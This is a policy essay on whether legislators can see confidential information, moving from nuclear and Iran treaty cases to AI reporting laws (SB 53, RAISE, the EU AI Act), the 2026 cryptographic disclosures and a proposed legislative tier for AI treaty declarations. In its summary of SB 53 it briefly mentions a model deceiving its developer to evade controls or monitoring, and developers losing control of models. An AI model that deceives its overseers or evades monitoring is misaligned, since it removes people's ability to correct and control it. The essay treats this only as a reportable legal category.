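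### Did publication do any harm?

The Washington Times (2009) reported that Christopher Bond, who would oppose New START the following year, called the document "a virtual treasure map for terrorists". The agencies that had compiled it told GAO that its release did not appear to have damaged national security. They had already removed anything of direct military importance, and most of the rest was available elsewhere. The Energy Department asked its laboratories to review their security but did not increase it at any site. Even so, officials said collecting the information in one place made it sensitive.

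Steven Aftergood, who had found the document, argued in the federation's *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage* that if publication had no bad effects, the document was not sensitive, and GAO should have questioned the secrecy instead of recommending more of it. He added that the IAEA had told the federation it did not object to publication.

His argument is convincing for the site locations but less so for the companies' figures. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission official told the federation that the document revealed some companies' capacity to enrich uranium, which might help foreign competitors. Aftergood knew of no sign that it had done so. But the Speaker of the House had asked GAO only about national security, so its finding of no apparent damage does not cover commercial losses, which would also be hard to spot within a few months.

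Some officials had a more political worry, telling GAO that other countries might check whether the American declaration was complete and press the IAEA to inspect more sites in the United States. One ambassador-level official told the federation that other governments would reduce their own cooperation if they saw how little the United States reported. These concerns are a poor reason to keep the declaration from legislators, who would presumably want to know if it was too thin to withstand scrutiny.

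GAO's recommendations led to some practical changes. According to GAO, the State Department now tells Congress in its covering letter that "none of the enclosed documents should be printed" or posted online, and each page carries an American label as well as the IAEA's. The printing office added a field for sensitive material to its order forms and trained its staff. The four agencies never completed the formal agreement on labels that GAO had wanted, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote to Congress that they had informally agreed to use both labels by February 2010 (NRC 2010). GAO could not find out whether the White House had changed anything.

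These were sensible fixes, and none of them reduced what Congress would see. The new sentence in the covering letter was probably the most useful, because it answered the question the House clerk had asked four offices.

### The Iran arrangements that Congress could not read

In July 2015 the United States and five other powers agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. On the same day, Iran and the IAEA signed the *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015), a separate plan to settle questions about Iran's earlier nuclear work. Iran would send written explanations by 15 August, the agency would finish its enquiries by 15 October, and its director general, Yukiya Amano, would report by 15 December. The plan referred to two further arrangements, one on the outstanding questions in general and one on Parchin, a military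 site, but did not include their text.

Congress had passed a law that spring giving itself time to review any nuclear agreement with Iran. The State Department sent the main agreement on 19 July without the text of either arrangement. Bob Corker, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, asked why the texts were missing at a 5 August hearing, which is printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *The Implications of Sanctions Relief Under the Iran Agreement* (2016). Wendy Sherman, an American negotiator, replied that the government could not hand over the texts because it did not have them. She and her experts had seen provisional versions during the talks, but never the final ones.

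Amano met members of the Foreign Relations Committee the same day. In *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Statement to Media After Meeting U.S. Senators*, Amano (2015) said he had a legal obligation to protect safeguards confidentiality. He also gave a practical reason, saying that if he broke his word to one country, "no country will share information with us" (*Access to IAEA Agreements With Iran Gets Controversial*, 2015). He later said he had the same duty for hundreds of similar arrangements with other members. Iran's ambassador to the agency also insisted on secrecy, according to Tasnim News Agency's *Iran Reminds IAEA about Confidentiality of Agreements*.

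This is a strong argument, and the United States benefits from the same rule. Sherman pointed out that the IAEA also has confidential arrangements with Washington, which it does not show to others. If American senators could read Iran's arrangements, Iranian legislators might ask to read the American ones. But the agency had been willing to go over the drafts with American negotiators because it wanted to discuss technical details with their experts. Senators could fairly ask why the negotiators could see a draft when the legislators reviewing the deal could not.

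The critics also had a legal case. The review law defined "agreement" to include side agreements and related materials, and the main deal required Iran to carry out the plan that mentioned the two arrangements. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 411* (2015) concluded that Obama had not sent Congress the whole agreement, so the review period had not begun. The House's reading seems the more natural one. Although the definition opens with agreements that include the United States or commit it to act, and these arrangements did neither, it also covers agreements between Iran and "any other parties". This reading was less useful in practice because the president could not send Congress documents he did not have.

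Corker wanted the texts because the arrangements would test how well the IAEA could investigate Iran. He asked Sherman whether the agency's own staff could enter Parchin and take samples, and she offered to answer in a classified session. He also complained that Iran would get sanctions relief however little the agency's final report revealed. Sherman replied that Iran first had to provide all the access the agency needed for that report. She added that American intelligence had already concluded Iran had worked on weapons until 2003, but agreed that access to Parchin mattered as a precedent.

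Senators got briefings instead of documents. Amano answered questions in private, and Sherman was to tell the whole Senate everything she knew about the arrangements in a classified session that afternoon. Corker added, "That you have been told." Senators would hear her account of somebody else's drafts and could not compare it with the final text. RFE/RL reported that Ben Cardin, the committee's senior Democrat, found the meeting with Amano helpful but "not a substitute for seeing the document".

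Two weeks later, what seemed to be one of the texts became public. An Associated Press reporter had copied out a draft of the Parchin arrangement, which two unnamed officials said matched the final version, and Fox News published the transcription as *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin* (2015). Under the draft, Iran would first send the agency photographs. Several news outlets concluded that Iran would inspect itself, which the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, August 20* called incorrect. Amano also denied it and said that the arrangements met the agency's usual standards, but he could not publish the final text to prove it, and this secrecy made the agency's work harder to defend.

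On 10 September the House passed its resolution by 245 votes to 186, but the resolution went no further. The same day, Senate Democrats blocked a measure to reject the deal, Israel National News reported. Ten days later Amano went to Parchin and entered the disputed location, which the agency had never visited before, according to *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* (2015). Congress learned that he could get in only after it had lost its chance to stop the deal.

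### Who could release the documents

| | Whose secret it was | Who could release it | What legislators could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical declarations | Private companies | The US government, in the national interest and normally after notice to the company | The original information, at the written request of a committee's chairman or senior minority member |
| US nuclear declaration, 2009 | US agencies and private companies | The US government | The full draft, 59 days before it went to the IAEA |
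| IAEA arrangements with Iran, 2015 | The IAEA and Iran | Not the US government; the IAEA said it was legally bound to keep them secret | No official text, only private briefings |

Congress could see the privately owned information in the first two cases because the government held copies and Congress could require it to share them. The IAEA's ownership was a much bigger obstacle in 2015, because no American law could compel the agency to open its files. Congress had defined "agreement" very broadly, but it had not arranged for the government to obtain the texts. To do that, it would have needed a right of access in the deal itself, which Iran would have had to accept.

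Congress also had less leverage than the Senate had in 2010. A minority of senators who felt badly informed could have defeated New START, but the Iran deal would go ahead unless Congress passed a measure to stop it, which Obama could veto. Senators who thought they had seen too little therefore needed far more votes to block the deal, and the administration had less reason to press the IAEA on their behalf.

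## What legislators receive under current AI reporting laws

Congress could not read the IAEA's 2015 arrangements with Iran partly because the US government had no copies. Governments have since begun to collect confidential reports from AI developers, so they increasingly have documents they could share with legislators. But the laws that require these reports mostly let officials decide whether legislators see them, and one of the most serious disclosures of 2026 reached the US government without any such law requiring it.

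### What developers publish and file in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 calculations. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

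A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for dangerous abilities, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. When it releases a frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results, and describes how much outside evaluators were involved.

The developer may black out trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The act does not specify who may ask to see that text.

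Three kinds of report stay confidential. Most go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency:

| Confidential report | Who receives it | When | May officials pass it to the Legislature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its own models | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The act gives no express permission |
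| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | Yes, if they choose to |
| Warning from an employee who works on these risks | Attorney General, among others | At any time | Yes, if they choose to |

The public cannot obtain any of them under California's public records law. Before sending the second or third kind to legislators, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety.

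The summaries of internal use may be the most revealing of the three, because they can cover models that the public has never seen. They are also the hardest for legislators to get. The act requires the office to limit access to personnel with a "specific need to know", and does not list these summaries among the papers that officials may send to the Legislature. A committee might try to subpoena them, but the act does not mention subpoenas. Under the American chemical weapons law, by contrast, a committee's chairman or senior minority member can get a company's original declaration by asking in writing.

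The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. It covers four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

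A developer apparently does not have to report the theft of a frontier model if nobody has yet been harmed. A legislator who received every incident report might still not learn that a foreign government had the model.

### The yearly report to the Legislature

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for employees' warnings. Both reports must be anonymised and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

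Suppose a model deceives its developer in March 2027 in the way the act describes, and the developer reports this in April. The office reviews the report and could tell legislators at once, but it doesn't have to. If it doesn't, legislators might first learn of the incident in 2028, as part of a yearly total that doesn't name the company. Few companies are large enough to meet the definition, so even a short description might identify the developer. This gives the office a reason to keep its yearly report vague.

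The exemption from public records law covers the underlying reports but does not mention the yearly ones, so journalists will probably be able to read the yearly reports too. The totals could still be useful, since a rise from two incidents to twenty would give a committee good grounds for a hearing.

At such a hearing, legislators might learn more from employees than from the reports. California law already protects people who report a violation of the law to a public body's inquiry. SB 53 extends protection to employees who warn of a serious danger that may not be illegal, but it names the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain colleagues as the people they may tell, not state legislators.

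Federal rules could reduce the incident reports California receives. Under SB 53, the state office that collects these reports may accept compliance with a federal reporting standard instead, even if that standard does not require any report to the state. Reports would then go to Washington, and the yearly report to the Legislature could be nearly empty. SB 53 also gives way to federal law that preempts it, and to a federal agency's contract with a developer where the two strictly conflict. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, so the threat to SB 53 comes from the courts and Congress.

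### Does a threshold of 10^26 catch the right models?

SB 53 covers models based on their training compute, the number of calculations used to train them. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 calculations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 in later training, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the act would apply.

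In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. It also wrote that outside estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

If Anthropic counts compute the way the act does, most of its 2026 models were not legally frontier models. Anthropic would not have had to publish transparency reports for them, assess the risks of using them internally or report incidents involving them. The act encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models. Companies can publish the same information voluntarily, but the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies only to frontier models. The act's protections for employees are broader and apply to dangers from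 any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, regardless of compute.

Legislators could easily have misjudged how much the law covered. The act does not require developers to publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Someone who put a model's total at 2 × 10^26 operations would assume the law applied, when the true figure might have been 7 × 10^25. Anthropic's statement corrects the estimates, but the law regulates Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check its figures either.

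A fixed threshold also covers less as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 4 × 10^26 calculations to train in 2025 would take 10^26 in 2027 and 5 × 10^25 in 2028. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without reporting anything.

The California Legislature anticipated some of this and required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions and send legislators its recommendations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. The department has to weigh conflicting aims. It should prefer a definition that developers can apply before they start training, which favours one based on compute. But it should also prefer a definition that outsiders can verify, and Anthropic's statement suggests that outsiders have been bad at estimating compute. A test of what a model can do would track the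 danger more closely, but a developer could be sure of the result only after training.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and issue yearly reports. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so New York's legislators received nothing under it in 2026.

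The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below that level as posing systemic risk. Developers must notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold, keep technical documentation that includes the amount of training compute, and provide it on request. The Commission can therefore find out how much compute a model's training used, while Californian legislators and journalists have to guess.

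The European Parliament has no comparable right. Article 78 of the act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the law to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. It expressly allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements, but has no similar provision for Parliament. The act does require the Commission to report to Parliament, mainly on how well the law works and whether it needs amending.

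Members of Parliament may have another way to obtain confidential information. A 2010 framework agreement between Parliament and the Commission allowed Parliament's president and the chairs of the committees concerned, among others, to request it from the Commission. The two sides could agree on conditions such as a secure reading room. Most members would depend on those few office-holders to ask, as members of Congress do under the chemical weapons law.

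### What Congress can require

Congress has apparently not given itself any general right to AI developers' safety reports. The closest federal measure was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report to the Commerce Department training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Even while the order was in force, legislators would have had to ask the executive branch for the reports.

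Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would make developers submit their most advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme, and the department would then send Congress recommendations for permanent oversight. Legislators would get the department's conclusions, but not necessarily the developers' files. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027.

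Existing intelligence law may matter more. The National Security Act of 1947 requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. If an AI company shares a secret with an intelligence agency, those committees have the best claim to be told. But the duty belongs to the agency, and officials could argue that a company's warning about its own research is not an intelligence activity.

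### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, and the names of the algorithms.

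Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the two algorithms its researchers had attacked and described both findings in detail. Neither attack affected systems in use. The companies had a much better reason for secrecy in December, because those discoveries concerned cryptography in use and details could help an attacker before organisations had switched to safer methods.

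SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because a mathematical discovery in a laboratory is not one of the act's four critical safety incidents. Nobody had come to harm, and no model had deceived its developer. The developer might also have left the discovery out of its quarterly risk summary, because the act counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, and here researchers were testing the model.

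The companies went instead to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the private conversations began in the summer and "the secret held for months". The table shows who is known to have learned what:

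| When (2026) | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption |
| By 2 December | Technology companies including Cloudflare | Something about the discoveries, in private briefings |
| 2 December | The public | AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" |
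| 5 December | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses |

The official warning of 2 December gave few details. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to remove several unapproved encryption methods, but did not state in its guidance that anyone had broken or weakened them. Eight large companies supported the warning, according to Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that "we were briefed on something".

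It is unclear whether anyone told Congress. The companies' statement mentions only "the US government". Neither VandeHei nor Matishak and Martin name a legislator or committee that the companies or agencies informed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the White House coordinated their announcements, but it does not name one either. The NSA could still have briefed the intelligence committees in secret, in which case the members could not have said so.

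*Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that on 17 November Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that AI was rapidly getting better at finding weaknesses in software. Software flaws are a different problem from flaws in the mathematics of encryption. But Rounds sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and a public letter is poor evidence of what he had heard in private.

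By then the government was doing more than receiving reports. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). Anthropic's pause had begun in October. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and whether to require that it see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or which agency would enforce them.

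VandeHei reported that the administration had also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He thought it was smart and proactive, and it may be, but Congress would find that hard to judge because informal requests to companies carry no reporting conditions like those the Senate attached to New START. Clayton's public statement, as Caputo and colleagues quoted it, relied on commitments the companies had made in a "White House Accord".

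OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "who sees what when" was properly the government's decision, Geo News reported. He did not distinguish between the executive and Congress, but the distinction is important for oversight. For example, because the discovery dates are missing, a legislator cannot work out how long the companies waited before telling the NSA, or how long the NSA waited before warning everyone else. An attacker would gain little from the dates alone, although they might give a rival some idea of how quickly the models were improving.

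Unlike the senators who listed the missing New START documents in June 2010, most legislators in 2026 may not have known there was anything to request, and the government did not need their votes.

### Compared with a newspaper reader

| Scheme | What anyone can read | What a legislator might learn beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and probably the yearly totals | Details of particular incidents and employees' warnings, if officials pass them on |
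| New York's RAISE Act | From 2027, safety protocols and probably the new office's yearly reports | Nothing in 2026; after that, whatever the office shares |
| EU AI Act | A list of models with systemic risk and summaries of training data | Confidential documents, if the Commission agrees to provide them |
| US federal government | Official warnings and company statements | Classified details, if an agency briefs the member's committee |

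A congressional majority can also subpoena documents. Democrats gain that power when they take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the AI and technology investigations that members have promised. A subpoena could in principle cover the discovery dates or the NSA's requests to the laboratories, although the administration might resist on national security grounds. Republicans, then in the minority, will have no subpoena power. Unless they sit on a committee that receives classified briefings, they may know little more about the weaknesses than newspapers have reported.

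## A legislative tier for confidential AI treaty declarations

California's incident reports and the warnings to the NSA came from American companies. An international AI agreement would also involve another government's secrets. Senators would have to judge whether that government's declarations about its chips, data centres, training runs or models were true and complete. As of early December 2026, no agreement with such declarations was in force, and there was no public sign that governments were negotiating one.

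### What exists and what researchers have proposed

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent did not mention any exchange of data in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

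Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government over the summer to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary.

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards AI much more capable than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure computing power in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip. Their main rules on declarations and secrecy are:

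- Within 120 days after the treaty enters into force, each member gives a new international technical body a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Members update it at least every 90 days.
- Before any training run above 10^22 calculations, the member reports the training code, the training data and the expected size of the run. American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in person. Runs above 10^24 calculations are banned.
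- The technical body protects commercial and state secrets, but it passes everything it receives or produces to the United States and China without filtering it.
- The body's director-general may give the public detailed information if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

None of these rules gives legislators a role. In their commentary on another article, Scher and colleagues suggest that the treaty's staff might adopt intelligence agencies' practice of requiring the supplying agency's permission before anyone passes on shared information. They note that this can exclude "potentially even oversight bodies". Congress could then be in the same position as it was with the IAEA's arrangements with Iran, except that this time its own government would have the documents.

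The draft would also allow amendments without another vote by legislators. Amendments would take effect once the members of an Executive Council agree, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. After the Senate consented to one limit on training, the president could agree to a different one.

Other proposals leave the same gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that organisations confidentially declare their model weights, training code and data on how people use their models. It treats declarations of who owns chips as less sensitive than declarations of how the owners use them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports.

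*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) develops this into a kind of tiered disclosure. Each company would log every job its chips run, and the public would see a few percentages drawn from the logs. In the paper's example, the share of computing power a company uses to make AI more capable falls from 66% to 20% after it agrees to slow down. The scheme places auditors between the logs and the public but does not mention legislators.

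Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the measures in eight proposals, from satellite surveillance to kill switches. Their lists don't mention legislatures, and they left the question of who would govern such a regime to other researchers. None of the proposals appears to give legislators a right to read declarations. One reason may be that researchers have mostly treated verification as a problem between governments. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), for example, defines verifiability as how well the states involved can tell whether other states are complying. A senator, however, needs to tell whether her own government is right about the other state.

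### How a legislative tier could work

A legislative tier would give legislators more information than the public gets but less than the treaty partner gets. All 100 senators should be able to read the core papers, because all of them vote on the treaty. Each could bring one cleared aide, including to closed hearings, which the 2010 rules did not allow for most senators. The leaders from both parties on the Foreign Relations, Armed Services and Intelligence committees could also ask for any page of the full file.

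Some members of the House would need access too. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government might have to take over privately owned chips and compensate the owners, and the House would have to approve the money.

The core papers would be:

- The other state's site list, with the location, owner and number of chips at each data centre.
- The intelligence agencies' monitoring assessment, with a level of confidence for each limit and any disagreement between agencies.
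- The text of every side arrangement, or a statement that the government does not have it.
- The parts of the negotiating record that deal with any provision the two governments have described differently in public.

The tier would exclude serial numbers, training code and model weights. Senators don't need these to vote, and a thief could do much more with a model's weights than with a site list.

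Timing is harder because, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would file their first registers up to four months after the treaty entered into force. Senators would vote before seeing any of the data, as they did on New START. The two states could exchange site lists when they sign, but a state may not want to reveal its sites before the other is bound. In that case, the treaty could enter into force in two steps, with the exchange first and the limits 60 days later. Senators would still vote without the list, but they could make their consent conditional on reading it before the limits applied.

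The other papers could reach senators 60 days before the committee votes. If important new evidence arrived, the committee would wait at least 14 days before voting. In 2010, the agencies reported new intelligence on 15 September, and the committee voted on New START the next day. Under this rule, it could not have voted before 29 September. After ratification, legislators would get each 90-day update within 15 days, and would hear about a proposed amendment before the president agreed to it. They would also need quick notice of emergency changes, because the draft lets the director-general immediately alter a training limit for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

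Congress would need technical advice from people who do not work for the intelligence agencies or the AI companies. A small security-cleared team at the Government Accountability Office, with specialists in chips, networks and satellite imagery, could write a note on the monitoring assessment. Senators would read the note and the assessment before the vote.

To inform the public, the Intelligence Committee would also have to publish an unclassified summary at least two weeks before the vote, with a finding on each main provision, as it did for START in 1992. If the chairman and the senior minority member could not agree on a text, each would publish one.

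Any member who had read the core papers could also publish a short dissent. A panel appointed by both party leaders would have ten days to remove details that exposed a site or an intelligence source. It could not change the member's conclusion and would have to say how many words it removed. A senator could write, for example, that the public summary overstated the agencies' confidence that no data centre was missing. Christopher Bond could say something like this on the Senate floor in 2010, but his reasons stayed in a classified letter.

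### Five data centres and 30,000 hidden chips

Suppose a state declares five data centres, with 100,000, 80,000, 60,000, 40,000 and 20,000 chips, and hides another 30,000 chips at a sixth. Each chip is as powerful as an H100. The state has declared 300,000 of its 330,000 chips and left out about 9%.

That would be enough for a serious violation. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 calculations a second. If the hidden chips run at 40% of that speed, together they do 30,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 1.2 × 10^19, calculations a second. They would reach 10^24 calculations, the draft treaty's limit for a run, in less than a day. A run of 10^26, the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, would take about 98 days.

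The public sees only the total of 300,000. Outsiders could compare it with independent estimates of who owns the world's chips, but these are too rough to reveal a gap of 30,000. Epoch AI, a research group, had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The hidden chips would be less than 1% of the 4.5 million left untraced. If the state had declared only half of its chips, outsiders would be more likely to notice.

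A journalist might find the sixth data centre in satellite pictures, but she could not show that the state had hidden it, because she would not know which sites the state had declared. A legislator could check the site list and see that it has no data centre at that address and none with about 30,000 chips. The list would therefore let legislators use evidence that outsiders find but cannot interpret.

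Without such a tip, a legislator would probably not discover the hidden chips, but could discover that the administration was too confident. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from public research that data centres with at least 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They think nobody can rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if someone does try to hide them. Intelligence agencies may do better, but if their assessment were similar, a senator would know that it did not support a claim that the list was complete.

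The state could make detection even harder by splitting up the hidden chips. Thirty sites with 1,000 chips each would use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and a group of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. But splitting up the chips would make it harder to train one large model on all of them, although researchers are getting better at training over slow connections.

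The treaty partner has the full file and can send inspectors. Checking chips against their unique identifiers is quite practical, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it could be ready in less than a year. But inspectors who counted every chip at the five declared sites would find exactly 300,000, because the declaration is correct about each site. However often they visited those sites, they would not learn that the declaration is incomplete.

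The serial numbers could show this. About 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, according to the United Nations (2025). If the sellers' records listed 330,000 chips delivered to the state and the register listed 300,000, the partner would know which 30,000 were missing. The comparison would miss smuggled chips and chips made in the state's own factories. The state might also claim that the missing chips had broken before the treaty began, or were scattered in groups too small to declare.

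The partner could then ask to inspect a suspected site. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the host must give access within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously. If the state hiding the chips were China or the United States, it could veto the inspection. A senator could find this weakness in the treaty's text without seeing any classified evidence.

| Who | What they have | What they could notice |
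|---|---|---|
| The public | The total of 300,000 | A total far below outside estimates, but not a gap of 30,000 |
| A legislator | The site list and the monitoring assessment | A reported data centre that is not on the list, or an official claim that the assessment does not support |
| The treaty partner | The full file and inspections | A wrong count at a declared site, or missing serial numbers if it can get the sellers' records |

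If the state had instead put the extra chips in the data centre it declared as having 60,000, inspectors would count 90,000 there. A legislator would still see 60,000 on the site list, and would learn of the violation only if the executive reported it.

### Four premises and their objections

The argument for a legislative tier has four premises:

1. Legislators need the decisive evidence to vote on a treaty, but not every record.
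2. Cleared legislators can test that evidence.
3. Voters can judge legislators from what is public.
4. Other states will accept this access.

The example supports the claim that legislators don't need most of the records. A list of 300,000 serial numbers would be useless to a senator, who needs to know whether anyone has compared it with the sellers' records and what they found. But she would have to rely on the executive to tell her, and an administration that wants the treaty might not mention the missing 30,000, or might never make the comparison.

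Each quarter, the technical team could choose one site at random and compare its full file with what legislators had been told. If the executive had misdescribed one of five sites, and the team chose a different site each time, it would have an 80% chance of finding the error within a year. These checks would not reveal evidence that officials had kept out of the file. For that, legislators would depend on people inside the government or the companies. The draft treaty protects anyone who reports a violation to the technical body or to "a Party", but it is unclear whether this includes a member of Congress, though American law could settle the point.

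The objection to having legislators test the evidence is that they lack expertise. Deeks (2025), in *The Double Black Box*, calls national security decisions a black box because the government classifies so much of what goes into them. AI adds a second, because people often cannot explain how a system reached its result. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* calls Congress a surrogate for the public but points to its thin staffing. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Deeks said in a lecture that oversight by Congress and the courts was imperfect and reactive.

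Deeks is mainly concerned with governments that use AI, but the same problem could arise in monitoring a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, it found every site that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one. A senator need not understand the program to ask for its error rate at each size, and the technical team could check the answer. But programmers measure error rates on data centres they already know about, so nobody can say how often the program would miss one that a government had disguised, and better staff would not change that.

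Legislators could probably test the evidence well enough to catch an exaggerated claim, but it is much less clear that voters could then judge the legislators. In 2010, voters could not tell whether Dianne Feinstein or Bond was right about the intelligence estimate. A legislative tier could produce more such disagreements, since more people would have read the secret papers.

In his 1999 essay "Democratic Secrecy", the political theorist Dennis Thompson accepts that some policies cannot work if officials make them public. But he argues that the decision to keep something secret must itself be open to public debate, so that citizens can at least judge whether the secrecy is justified. For an AI treaty, this would mean publishing the rules on who may read what, and the reasons for them. Voters who had not seen the site list could then still object, for example, that it was too secret.

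Knowing the rules would not let voters determine which senator was right about the evidence, but the public summary would narrow the question. If both senators signed a finding that the agencies would probably detect a large hidden data centre but might miss a small one, their remaining disagreement would be about whether a small one mattered, and voters could follow that argument. If the senators disagreed about what the agencies could detect, voters would know what the dispute was about but could not resolve it. The claim that voters can judge is therefore the weakest of the four, and it holds better for disagreements about policy than about secret facts.

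Other states may worry most about leaks. A hundred senators and a hundred aides are a lot of readers, and information can also get out by accident, as it did in 2009 when clerks put the list of American nuclear sites online. The IAEA's director general thought that governments would stop sharing information if he broke his word to one of them.

A leaked site list might do only limited harm. It could help saboteurs or commercial rivals, but other governments would probably learn little from it, since Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies already know where the large data centres are. The monitoring assessment is much more sensitive, because a state could learn from it how to hide 30,000 chips. But that document would be American, so the treaty partner would have no reason to object to senators reading it, and the US executive would have more to fear from a leak than the partner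 would.

Russia signed New START, which restricted what each government could publish but apparently not what it could show its own legislature, so there is some precedent for foreign acceptance of a legislative tier. An AI treaty could go further and name legislators and their cleared staff as authorised readers, which would prevent a later dispute over whether the supplier of the data had to give permission. China might ask for the same access for its own legislature. That would give more people access to American data without adding much oversight, because China's legislature has little independence from its government. Nobody knows whether China would agree to a clause naming legislators as readers, because there is no AI agreement to test the point.

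### Where the comparison with missiles weakens

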